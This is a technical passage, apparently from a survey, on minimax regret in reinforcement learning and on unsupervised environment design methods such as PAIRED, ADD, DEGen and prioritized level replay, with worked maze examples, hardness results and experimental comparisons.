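For a trained agent, the scale comes from the designer's reward function, and the designer may set it without noticing. For example, the discount factor in the mouse's return formula can reverse which of two mistakes has more regret. With a discount factor of 0.999, never reaching cheese that is 50 moves away has a regret of 0.952, and taking 12 moves to reach cheese that is 10 moves away has a regret of 0.002. With a discount factor of 0.9, the regrets are 0.006 and 0.074. An adversary that maximizes regret would then train the mouse on the nearby cheese instead of the distant cheese that it never reaches.

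Savage discussed when people can write down such numbers with any confidence. One case, which he credited to von Neumann, is a venture that can only succeed or fail, where the values can be 1 and 0 without loss of generality. The mouse's maze comes close to this with a discount factor of 0.999, provided the designer thinks reaching the cheese matters equally in every maze. A robot that performs many different tasks has no such natural scale.

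Even on an agreed scale, the rule can greatly increase regret in other cases to reduce it slightly in the worst case. Savage illustrated this with the coin problem described earlier. The usual estimate is the fraction of tosses that came up heads, and the minimax regret estimate moves that fraction slightly toward one half. After 100,000 tosses, this lowers the worst expected regret by about 0.6%, and it only helps if the true probability is within about 0.04 of one half. If the true probability is 0.8, the expected regret is about 55% higher than with the usual estimate. Savage accepted this as a valid objection. The same problem could occur in training, where the rule would favor an agent with slightly lower regret in the worst level even if its regret were much higher in all the others.

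### Changing plans partway

An agent whose decision rule depends on the menu can also abandon its own plans, because the menu shrinks as time passes. Suppose the mouse reaches a junction where it can commit to Z or walk on to a later junction that offers X and Y. It doesn't know which level it is in and will learn nothing on the way. Under minimax regret, the mouse plans to walk on and choose Y. At the later junction Z is no longer available, so the mouse chooses X instead. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) studies how far people's choices can depend on the available options and still be consistent over time, using anticipated regret as a test case.

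The mouse can avoid the reversal by continuing to measure regret against all the options available at the start. Z then still counts, so the mouse still chooses Y at the later junction.

A different problem is that minimax regret can ignore new evidence if it is applied after the evidence arrives. In the fork example, cheese on the left is worth 0.9 and cheese on the right is worth 0.6. Suppose the mouse also has a sense of smell that points to the correct branch 90% of the time. A mouse that plans in advance can decide to follow the smell, which keeps its expected regret to at most 0.09. If it instead waits for the smell and then applies minimax regret afresh, both locations are still possible, so the table of regrets is the same as before. The mouse goes left 60% of the time whatever it smells, and its expected regret is 0.36.

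Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, address a general form of this problem. When people represent their uncertainty by a set of probability distributions and update each one separately, they don't always learn appropriately from evidence. Halpern and Leung therefore give each distribution a weight, and distributions that predicted the evidence badly count for less. If the mouse smells cheese on the left, the possibility that the cheese is on the right gets one ninth the weight of the possibility that it is on the left. A mouse that minimizes its largest weighted regret then goes left about 93% of the time.

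Judging from how the objective is defined, neither problem should arise within an episode for an agent trained as described so far. Training scores a complete policy, including its response to every smell, against the best return available from the start of the level. The network then carries out that policy without recalculating any regrets. The inconsistency could return if a developer split episodes and treated each later position as a new level, because the benchmark would no longer include options the agent had already passed up.

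## Can a minimax regret policy be computed exactly?

A minimax regret policy can be computed exactly if the problem is small. Researchers worked on this before deep learning, and some still do, using problems they can write out in full as a **Markov decision process** (MDP). An MDP lists every state, the actions available in it, the reward for each action and the probabilities of moving to other states. Given these numbers, standard algorithms find an optimal policy efficiently.

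In an uncertain MDP, the planner has only ranges or a list of candidate values for some of the model's parameters. Each choice of values gives a complete model of the environment, which corresponds to a level. Unlike the mouse, which sees its whole maze, a policy here can't observe which model it is in, so a single policy usually can't be optimal in all of them.

### Uncertain rewards

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) starts from the difficulty of putting exact numbers on what a user wants. Suppose the mouse can turn left to fetch cheese or right to fetch bread. Its owner values the cheese somewhere between 0.2 and 1 and the bread somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 (with no discounting). If the mouse goes left with probability x, its regret is 0.6(1 − x) when the cheese is worth 1 and the bread 0.4, and 0.4x when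 the cheese is worth 0.2 and the bread 0.6. These are equal at x = 0.6, which gives the smallest worst-case regret, 0.24.

In a larger MDP, Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If f is the list of these frequencies and r is the list of rewards, the expected return is r · f, the sum of each reward times its frequency. The problem then becomes:

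minimize δ, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every possible r and every rival policy g

Here δ is an upper bound on the regret of f, and each pair of a reward function and a rival policy adds one constraint. Only each reward's minimum and maximum matter, but 50 rewards with independent ranges have 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations of these extremes.

Constraint generation avoids listing them all. One calculation finds the best policy against the few pairs on the list so far. A second calculation finds the reward function and rival policy that give this policy the most regret, and adds them to the list. The first calculation can only underestimate the worst regret, because its list is incomplete. When the two calculations agree, the policy is optimal. The cheese and bread example takes three rounds:

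| Round | Probability of going left | Worst regret on the list so far | Actual worst regret | Rewards that cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Cheese 1, bread 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Cheese 0.2, bread 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | Either of these |

The slow calculation is the second, which chooses the rewards and the rival policy together and needs a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier found the exact version feasible only for small MDPs. Allowing fractional values for those variables made the calculation far faster, with an average error in minimax regret well under 10%.

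### Choosing the next question

The same calculation can guide questions to the user. Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy or the worst-case rival policy collects that reward. They then ask the user a question that halves the range of the reward with the largest product.

In the example, the owner would be asked whether the cheese is worth at least 0.6. If the answer is yes, going left must be optimal, because the bread is worth at most 0.6. The regret drops to zero even though the cheese could still be worth from 0.6 to 1. If the answer is no, the minimax regret falls from 0.24 to 0.13, and the questions continue until the regret is acceptable.

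Regan and Boutilier tested this with simulated answers on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, so 50 unknown rewards. Regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. By the end, the reward ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler rule that always halved the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

They also tested the faster approximation on a problem of sharing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When maximin guided the policies and questions instead, the questions covered 68%. UED, by contrast, varies the environment and takes the reward as correct in every level.

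### Why regret can't be worked out state by state

When transition probabilities are uncertain, maximin is much easier to compute than minimax regret if the uncertainties are independent, meaning that one action's true probabilities place no limits on another's. The planner can then work backward from the goal and assume the worst about each action separately. This doesn't work for minimax regret, because regret is measured against the best policy for one whole model.

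Suppose the mouse wants to reach the cheese in as few moves as possible. Turning right takes it there in 4 or 9 moves, depending on the passage. Turning left takes it to a junction in 1 move, where it can enter a tunnel that takes 1 or 11 more moves, or follow a detour that always takes 6. It can't see ahead or turn back. The total number of moves for each route is:

| | Short tunnel, short right passage | Short tunnel, long right passage | Long tunnel, short right passage | Long tunnel, long right passage | Worst regret |
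|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then tunnel | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Left, then detour | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Right | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Of these three routes, the detour has the smallest worst-case regret, but a mouse that calculates regret one state at a time turns right instead. At the junction, either the detour or the tunnel can take 5 more moves than the other, so the worst loss there is 5 whichever the mouse picks. At the start, turning left can lose another 3 moves even if the mouse chooses perfectly afterward, because the best route on the left might take 7 moves when the right passage takes 4. Adding 3 and 5 gives 8 for turning left, compared with 7 for turning right.

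That choice is wrong because the loss of 3 requires a long tunnel and the detour's loss of 5 requires a short one, so they cannot both occur in the same model. Regan and Boutilier avoided this kind of calculation for uncertain rewards because it gives the adversary too much power.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) derives a state-by-state recursion for regret and claims that it finds the exact minimax regret policy when uncertainties are independent. The tunnel and the right passage are independent here, but the recursion's policy still turns right. The proof shows that an adversary who picks the model's parameters action by action has the same combinations available as one who picks a whole model at once. The proof doesn't address the benchmark, which the recursion takes from a different model at each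 step.

### How hard is the exact problem?

Xu and Mannor studied regret under uncertain rewards in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (2009). In *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2013), Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues write that existing algorithms handled only uncertain rewards because of the complexity of the problem Xu and Mannor described.

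Later papers prove that the problem is **NP-hard**. An efficient algorithm for it would also efficiently solve a large class of well-known puzzles, which most computer scientists think is impossible. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof that uses one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, where the task is to set a row of switches to meet every requirement on a list, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 7 on".

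The construction has one state per switch and one model per requirement. In each state, the policy sets that switch on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 as soon as a setting meets the current model's requirement. With no discounting, the best achievable return in every model is 1, because any single requirement can be met. A deterministic policy with zero regret in every model must therefore meet all the requirements at once, so finding such a policy solves the puzzle.

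The models in this proof are linked, since each one fixes what happens in every state. But *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a minimax regret policy is NP-hard even when the uncertainties are independent and the policy can randomize. Checking whether a given policy's worst regret is below some limit is also hard. Maximin, by contrast, becomes hard without independence. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that maximin is NP-hard for non-randomized policies if one transition model holds throughout the run.

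Uncertain transitions also make the problem harder because the worst case may not lie at an extreme. Engelen and colleagues give an example with one unknown probability x, in which the returns of two policies differ by x(1 − x)/(4 − x). The difference is zero when x is 0 or 1, but it peaks at about 0.07 near x = 0.54. Checking only the extremes would make the two policies look equally good.

### Approximations for uncertain dynamics

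Ahmed and colleagues simplify the problem by sampling a limited number of complete models and minimizing the worst regret among them. They write this as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem that combines yes-or-no choices with ordinary numbers. The program is exact for deterministic policies on the sampled models, but randomized policies need an extra approximation. Each additional model makes the program harder to solve, so they generate extra models and keep only a subset whose optimal policies differ as much as possible.

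They also propose a measure that is easier to compute, cumulative expected regret. It adds up, over every step, the difference between the best immediate reward available in that state and the reward for the chosen action. This can be worked out state by state when uncertainties are independent, but it ignores where actions lead. A mouse that sits in a corner far from the cheese never passes up an immediate reward, so its cumulative expected regret is zero although its real regret is nearly 1. Lutz and colleagues tested a later version of the measure on a power management problem, where it produced a policy with a worst-case regret of 31.5, when the lowest possible was 5.92.

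Rigter and colleagues instead compare whole sequences of n steps and make the adversary keep the same model throughout each sequence. The resulting estimate of a policy's worst regret is never too low. In the tunnel example, sequences long enough to cover the whole route would give the correct regrets of 8, 5 and 7. But the number of situations to consider can grow exponentially with n.

In one of their tests, an underwater glider had to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time of day, with 12 models based on hourly forecasts of the currents. In this test and a simulated disaster rescue, their method with longer sequences did better than the program from Ahmed and colleagues. They attribute this to the limited memory of the method's policies, which can depend on the time step as well as the state. On a medical problem with 140 states, 3 treatments and 15 models, the older program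 found no solution within the 600-second limit.

### Regret against a baseline policy

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) measure regret against a policy already in use, such as a hospital's current treatment strategy, instead of the best possible policy. They look for the policy that maximizes the smallest improvement over this baseline across all the models. Keeping the baseline guarantees an improvement of zero, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true model is among those considered.

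Choosing actions at random can improve the guarantee. In one example, one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first model and by 0 in the second, and another action does the reverse. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but tossing a coin between them gives an expected improvement of 0.5 in both models.

Petrik and colleagues argue that the problem remains NP-hard when the comparison policy is a fixed baseline that doesn't change with the model, even with independent uncertainties. The baseline's return depends on the same uncertain transitions as the new policy's return, so the adversary can't make one worse without affecting the other. According to Engelen and colleagues, the original hardness proof worked only under a restriction on the policies, which their own proof removes.

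The problem becomes easy if the planner knows exactly what happens under the baseline. The baseline then has the same return in every model, so maximizing the smallest improvement is the same as maximin. Petrik and colleagues use this as an approximation, which is reasonable when most of the data come from running the baseline.

### How large a problem can be solved?

Lutz and colleagues developed KAPS, an exact search for a minimax regret policy over a finite list of models. It considers only deterministic policies that depend on nothing but the current state. KAPS fixes or forbids one action at a time. After each step, it finds the best policy still allowed in each model, which may differ between models, and takes the largest regret among them. Any single policy that obeys the same restrictions must have at least that much worst-case regret. If the best policy found so far has worst-case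 regret that is no higher, KAPS discards the branch.

On a laptop with a five-minute limit, KAPS proved that its policy was optimal in 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for the program from Ahmed and colleagues. Some of its results were:

| Problem | States | Actions | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine maintenance | 501 | 4 | 18 | Optimal in 9 seconds |
| Taxi | 501 | 7 | 6 | Optimal in 197 seconds |
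| Frozen lake, 5 by 5 | 25 | 4 | 5 | Optimal in 91 seconds |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 64 | 4 | 5 | Unproved; the minimum could be up to 20% lower |
| Disaster rescue | 100 | 8 | 20 | Unproved; the minimum could be up to 14% lower |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is to solve. KAPS solved a maintenance problem with 501 states in seconds but could not finish a frozen lake problem with 64 squares, where the layout of the holes is unknown.

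If the true model becomes known just before the policy has to run, a planner can prepare several policies and choose among them. Lutz and colleagues found that adding a second policy reduced regret the most, and eliminated it in two of their problems. Engelen and colleagues also prepare several policies, for problems with up to 1,813 states, but they use an approximate method.

The mouse's maze is far too large for any of these methods. A table of the mouse's policy would need an entry for each of the roughly 5 × 10^54 mazes it could see. A planner could sample a few mazes, but the guarantee would cover only those. Rigter and colleagues found that policies planned on 15 sampled models also did well on 100 new ones. However, a random sample of 100 would probably miss a problem that occurs in one maze in 10,000.

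Constraint generation handles rare cases by searching for the model with the most regret instead of relying on sampling to find it. PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues, uses neural networks for both the search and the policy. This makes larger problems feasible, but there is no longer a proof that the result is optimal.

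## How can a learned adversary propose high-regret environments?

PAIRED trains a neural network to build levels in which the agent falls short of what was possible. It is one case of a general scheme that Dennis and colleagues define formally. They start from an **underspecified environment**, a simulator whose free parameters are still open. If Θ is the set of possible settings and Π is the set of policies, an **environment policy** is a function

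Λ: Π → Δ(Θ)

where Δ(Θ) is the set of probability distributions over Θ. The function takes the agent's current policy and returns a level distribution. UED then alternates between two steps: it draws levels from Λ(π) and trains π on them, which produces a new π and so a new distribution. In the full definition the parameters can also change at every time step, so a level might include a sequence of pushes on a robot's joints.

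### Three environment policies

The explorer and the runner from the earlier example show how three environment policies differ. Maze A was open, maze B was intricate, and maze C had no path to the cheese.

| Environment policy | Λ(π) | Levels for the explorer | Levels for the runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | The same distribution for every π | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Return-minimizing adversary | The level where V(π; θ) is lowest | C | C |
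| Regret-maximizing adversary | The level where regret(π; θ) is highest | A | B |

*Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes an early return-minimizing adversary, a maze designer that learns to make the agent's route to the exit longer.

An environment policy also ranks agent policies by the expected return each earns on the levels chosen for it. Domain randomization ranks them by average return, and the return-minimizing adversary ranks them by worst-case return (maximin). The regret-maximizing adversary doesn't quite give the minimax regret ranking. Suppose one policy has its worst regret, 0.4, on a level where it earns 0.5, and another has its worst regret, 0.2, on a level where it earns 0.3. The first policy ranks higher by return on those levels, but the second ranks higher by minimax regret.

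Dennis and colleagues solve this in theory by mixing the highest-regret level with a baseline distribution. They choose the proportions separately for each policy, so that a policy with higher worst-case regret always has a lower expected return. They also prove that for almost any ranking of deterministic policies in a finite problem, some environment policy reproduces that ranking. The ranking only has to place one policy above another when its worst result in any level beats the other's best result, and to tie two policies that earn the same fixed return everywhere.

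PAIRED doesn't calculate these proportions. It relies instead on the game between the adversary and the agent.

### One round of PAIRED

The name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train. The **antagonist** is a second agent with the same kind of network, and its job is to show what was achievable. In the maze experiments, each round goes as follows:

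1. The adversary builds a maze one object at a time. It sees the whole maze so far, the step number and a random vector that lets it vary its designs. It places the agent's start, then the goal, then one wall per step.
2. The agent and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times, separately.
3. The trainer estimates the agent's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the agent's average return.
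4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this gap as their reward, and the agent receives minus the gap. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates all three networks.

Suppose each mouse gets four tries, with the usual discount factor of 0.999. The antagonist's best try reaches the cheese in 10 moves, for a return of 0.991. The agent reaches it on move 50 in two tries and fails in the other two, for an average return of 0.476. The gap is 0.515.

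Using the antagonist's best try matters when the two mice are equally good. If both reach the cheese about half the time, comparing their average returns gives an estimated regret of about zero, although the agent's true regret is about 0.5. At least one of the antagonist's four tries succeeds 15 times out of 16, so its best try gives a much better estimate of what was possible. In an environment that involves chance, though, the best try may just be lucky.

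The agent can't affect the antagonist's return, so it minimizes the gap by maximizing its own return. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) accordingly describes PAIRED as training both agents on ordinary return and only the adversary on the gap. Dennis and colleagues tried training the agents each way and found that ordinary return led to more complex behavior than the gap did. They attribute this to noise in the gap, because an agent trained on it gets a reward that varies with the other agent's luck, which it can't observe. But the agents in their main transfer tests were trained on the gap.

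### Why unsolvable mazes don't pay

If a wall seals off the cheese, both mice (the agent and the antagonist) get a reward of 0, and so does the adversary. The adversary gets a higher reward for any maze that the antagonist solves and the agent doesn't. The antagonist is included so that the adversary doesn't need information about which mazes are solvable. However, the adversary also gets 0 for a solvable maze that neither mouse has learned to solve, so the antagonist's ability limits which mazes the adversary can usefully propose.

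Dennis and colleagues argue that a bonus for speed also makes the adversary start with easy mazes. Suppose the agent always fails in two mazes and the antagonist always takes the shortest path. The gap is 0.991 if the cheese is 10 moves away and 0.906 if it is 100 moves away, so the adversary earns more from the maze with the nearby cheese and proposes it first. Once the agent has learned to reach that cheese, the gap there disappears and the adversary has to propose something harder. This produces a curriculum, a sequence of training levels of increasing difficulty, without anyone having to design it.

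This argument applies to mazes in which the agent always fails. If the agent reaches the nearby cheese half the time, the gap in that maze falls to about 0.5, and the adversary gets a higher reward for placing the cheese far away. The adversary may therefore switch to the harder maze while the agent is still unreliable in the easier one.

### What does the equilibrium theorem require?

Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent has a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. First, the three players are in a Nash equilibrium, so none of them can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Second, the adversary and the antagonist are playing their best joint response to the agent, so they can't gain by changing their strategies together.

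The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as a single player. This player chooses a maze and a policy for solving it, and if the policy is optimal for that maze, the player's payoff is the agent's regret there. This makes the game a two-player zero-sum game, to which the minimax theorem applies.

To see why the joint response matters, suppose both mice have learned to run to the top-left corner, and the adversary always puts the cheese there. If the adversary alone moves the cheese, both mice miss it and the gap stays at zero. If the antagonist alone learns to look elsewhere, it gains nothing, because the cheese is always in the corner. The agent can't improve either, since it already takes the shortest path. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the agent's regret is nearly 1 in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. The gap would become positive only if the adversary moved the cheese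 and the antagonist also learned to reach it.

Without the joint response, Dennis and colleagues prove only that, at equilibrium, the agent does at least as well as the antagonist in every level. The agent can always copy the antagonist, which would make the gap zero, so the gap at equilibrium can't be positive. If some other level had a positive gap, the adversary would switch to it. In the corner example this guarantee holds but is useless, because the antagonist fails in the same mazes. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) states the same limitation, that PAIRED minimizes regret only relative to the antagonist's policy if the adversary and the antagonist fail to coordinate.

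Together, the two results show that the premises of the stronger theorem are very demanding. If the adversary and the antagonist randomize independently, the agent can still copy the antagonist, so the gap at equilibrium is at most zero. But if they respond as well as they jointly can, the gap equals the agent's worst regret. Both can be true only if the agent's worst regret is zero.

A mouse that sees the whole maze can achieve zero regret. At the fork, the mouse can't see the cheese, and the lowest worst-case regret is 0.36. The theorem covers the fork only if the antagonist knows which branch the adversary has chosen, but in PAIRED the antagonist sees no more than the agent does. Giving the antagonist several tries partly compensates for this, because it may happen to find the cheese on one of them.

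### The 2020 experiments

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED in mazes where the agent sees only a 5 by 5 patch of squares and has to explore. They compared it with domain randomization and with a version that had no antagonist and rewarded the adversary when the agent's return was low. They also tried populations of agents and return-minimizing adversaries.

During training, only PAIRED kept producing mazes that had longer and longer paths but that the agent could still solve. The random mazes stayed equally hard, and the return-minimizing adversaries were not rewarded for helping the agent improve.

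The researchers then tested the agents on mazes they had never trained on, using 5 training runs per method and 10 trials per run in each maze. All three methods did well in an empty room. In the two hardest mazes, both designed by hand, the success rates were:

| | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimizing adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

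Each percentage comes from 50 trials, so 18% is 9 successes. The trials aren't independent, because each group of 10 used the same trained agent.

Later experiments did not reproduce PAIRED's lead over domain randomization. *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 12 mazes after 250 million training steps, and PAIRED's average success rate was 8% lower. Domain randomization also did far better with more training. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on random mazes for about 3.9 billion steps solved the Labyrinth maze in 51% of trials and StandardMaze in 99%. The zeros from 2020 therefore don't show that random mazes can't teach an agent to solve structured ones.

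Dennis and colleagues also tested a simulated hopping robot, with the adversary applying a twisting force (torque) to each joint at every time step. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the torque limit from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. At full strength, the return-minimizing adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed near zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary gains nothing from torques that also defeat the antagonist, and it kept the task feasible. The agent trained with PAIRED also did better when they changed the robot's mass and the friction. A developer could have limited the return-minimizing adversary by hand, but would first have had to find out how much torque was too much.

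### Why PAIRED breaks down

In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied why PAIRED performs worse than its theory suggests. One reason is that the adversary has a hard learning problem. To build a maze with 25 walls, it makes 27 placements, each on one of 169 squares, and receives a single reward only at the end, so it has to work out which placements were responsible. Both agents are also learning, so a maze that earned the adversary a high reward earlier may earn it none now.

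The adversary may respond by settling on a narrow set of designs. Mediratta and colleagues measured this with **entropy**, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many choices and low when it almost always makes the same one. The adversary's entropy collapsed before training ended. In one maze benchmark, its mazes had fewer walls as training went on, and the agent did badly in complex test mazes.

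A different failure occurred in a car racing game, where the adversary draws a track by placing 12 control points. Its early tracks suited the antagonist much better than the agent, and the agent never caught up. After about 2 million steps, the adversary switched to very simple tracks. Only the antagonist could drive these, so the performance gap remained large and the adversary had no incentive to change them. After 5 million steps, the agent still couldn't drive around a simple round track, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

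In this case, the agent really did have high regret on round tracks, so the adversary could earn its reward without proposing harder ones. The argument that regret creates a curriculum assumes that the agent will learn from the levels it fails, but this agent didn't learn from the round tracks.

A weak antagonist causes a different problem, because the adversary overlooks levels where the agent could do much better. Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the benchmark by using whichever of several agents did best in each maze. This did worse than a fixed antagonist, possibly because the adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing. But Chung and colleagues cite later work in which the idea improved learned adversaries, and they based their regret estimate on a version of it.

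### Repairing PAIRED

Mediratta and colleagues tested two main fixes. One is an **entropy bonus**, an extra reward for keeping choices varied, which they gave to the adversary and both agents. The other is **behavioral cloning**, in which one agent learns to imitate another's choices. If the antagonist can already drive the round track, for example, the agent can learn from it. They tried having only the agent imitate the antagonist, and also having each imitate the other.

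They compared the results with two methods that have no learned adversary. Robust PLR replays randomly generated levels that have high estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small edits to them. The table gives the average return on 20 racetracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits, and the average success rate on 12 test mazes:

| | Racing | Mazes, trained with 25 walls | Mazes, trained with 0 to 60 walls |
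|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One-way cloning | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way cloning | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way cloning | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way cloning | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Replay method | 531 (robust PLR) | 0.64 (robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

The entropy bonus helped in all three settings. Cloning was less reliable. Two-way cloning gave the best racing result when combined with the bonus, but on its own it made the maze agents worse than plain PAIRED. A different combination scored best in each setting, so a developer would have to tune the combination for each new environment. The researchers also chose their configurations using 3 of the 20 tracks and 3 of the 12 mazes, so the scores partly reflect environments used for tuning.

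On the racetracks, the best repaired version clearly beat robust PLR. In the mazes, it still did slightly worse than the replay methods, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Mediratta and colleagues also replaced the learned adversary with ACCEL's random edits while still scoring levels by the gap in return between the two agents. In the mazes, this variant did worse than adding an entropy bonus. In a walking task, it beat PAIRED but not ACCEL, which scores levels without an antagonist.

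### Guiding a diffusion model with regret

In their method, ADD, Chung and colleagues use a **diffusion model** as the adversary instead of training one by reinforcement learning. A diffusion model is a kind of neural network that generates data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Before the agent starts learning, they train the model on 10 million random mazes so that it can produce any sort of random maze. During the agent's training, they leave the model unchanged but push each generation step toward mazes with higher estimated regret.

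ADD maximizes regret and variety together. Its generator looks for the level distribution Λ that maximizes

E[regret(π; θ)] + H(Λ)/ω

where H(Λ) is the entropy of the distribution and ω sets how much regret counts relative to variety. The best distribution gives each level a probability proportional to exp(ω × regret). If ω is 5, a maze with a regret of 0.9 is about 55 times as likely as one with a regret of 0.1. If ω is close to zero, all mazes are about equally likely, which is domain randomization. If ω is very large, almost all the probability goes to the mazes with the most regret.

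Chung and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium when there are finitely many levels, states and actions, but the agent's policy at equilibrium is only approximately a minimax regret policy. The formula implies that the policy's worst regret is at most ln(N)/ω above the lowest possible value, where N is the number of levels. For the 5 × 10^54 mazes in the mouse's simulator, ln(N) is about 126. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 would therefore require an ω of about 1,260, which leaves little room for variety among mazes with different regrets.

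To guide the diffusion model toward mazes with higher regret, ADD requires an estimate of how a small change in the maze would change the regret. Running the agent in the maze doesn't provide this, so Chung and colleagues train another network, the environment critic, to predict the distribution of returns the agent would get in any given maze. They estimate regret as the average of the best predicted returns minus the average of all predicted returns. If the agent reaches the cheese half the time, the estimate is about 0.5.

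This calculation uses no antagonist, which avoids training a second agent but means the estimate can miss high regret. If the agent always fails in a solvable maze, an accurate critic predicts a return of 0 every time. The estimated regret is then 0, the same as in a maze where the cheese is sealed off. A capable antagonist could reveal the difference by reaching the cheese in the solvable maze.

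On the 12 test mazes, ADD solved 85% of trials and ACCEL 72%. When the diffusion model generated mazes without steering toward high regret, the agent solved 63%, about the same as with domain randomization, so the improvement came from the regret estimate. However, ACCEL uses many of its steps to evaluate levels without training the agent. When Chung and colleagues halved ADD's steps so that both agents had the same number of updates, ADD also solved 72%.

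Chung and colleagues also tested a two-legged walker on rough terrain, where most random levels were much too hard for an untrained agent. ADD made the terrain easier over time, which a simple search for harder levels would not do. Its agent was the only one to earn positive returns during training, and it had the highest return on all six test terrains, with an average of 149.6. They acknowledge that training may not converge to the equilibrium, that they have no tight bound on the error in estimated regret, and that the critic always lags slightly behind the agent.

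### Building the maze while the agent explores

Mead and colleagues return to a generator trained by reinforcement learning, but reward it more often. Their method, DEGen, starts with an empty plan. After each of the agent's moves, the generator fills in the squares that have just come into view, then receives the part of the regret estimate that comes from the agent's next few steps. It therefore gets feedback throughout the episode instead of only at the end, and it never fills in squares that the agent doesn't see. DEGen has no antagonist, and it uses a new regret estimator that Mead and colleagues developed for it.

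They tested it on ordinary mazes and on mazes with a locked door and a key. In most random mazes of the second kind, the agent can ignore the key, because the door doesn't block its path. Mazes in which the key is necessary are rare, and in larger grids they become harder to find by random sampling. The success rates on hand-designed test mazes, with every method using the new estimator, were:

| Training mazes | DEGen | PLR | ACCEL | Generator that builds the whole maze first |
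|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13, no key | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 13 by 13, with key | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 17 by 17, with key | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | not tested |
| 21 by 21, with key | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.31 | not tested |

The low scores in the last column show that a generator that has to plan everything in advance still does poorly with a better regret estimator. DEGen's lead over the better of the two replay methods is small until the mazes reach 21 by 21. DEGen also took about 26 hours per run, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. Every agent received the same number of updates, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best for a fixed amount of computing time.

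Building the maze as the mouse moves through it also gives the adversary an advantage. At the fork, a generator could wait for the mouse to go left and then put the cheese on the right, so choosing at random would no longer protect the mouse. DEGen reduces the incentive to do this by giving the generator no reward for levels the agent has never solved.

DEGen depends on knowing which parameters affect what the agent is about to see. That is easy in a grid, where each parameter is the content of one square. Mead and colleagues expect it to be much harder in 3D games and robotics. Some parameters, such as the friction of a floor, have to be set at the start because they affect a robot from its first step.

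## How do replaying and editing levels replace a learned adversary?

PAIRED's adversary has to learn how to build mazes before it can find the ones that the agent handles badly. Prioritized level replay (PLR) instead generates levels at random, scores each one by having the agent play it, and replays those with high scores, so it doesn't need to train a network to design levels. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small random changes to old ones that scored well.

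### How prioritized level replay works

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the method. It only requires a simulator that can reproduce a level on request, for example from the random seed that generated it. A list called the buffer holds the levels, with the latest score for each and the episode in which the agent last played it. Each episode has three steps:

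1. The trainer decides at random whether to generate a new level or replay one from the buffer.
2. The agent plays the level, and the learning algorithm updates the policy.
3. The trainer computes a score from that attempt and stores it with the episode number.

The score estimates how much the agent could still learn from the level. In the original version, it measures how far the agent's predictions of its return were from the actual return, whether too high or too low.

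When the trainer replays a level, it picks level i with probability

(1 − ρ) × (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β) + ρ × (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

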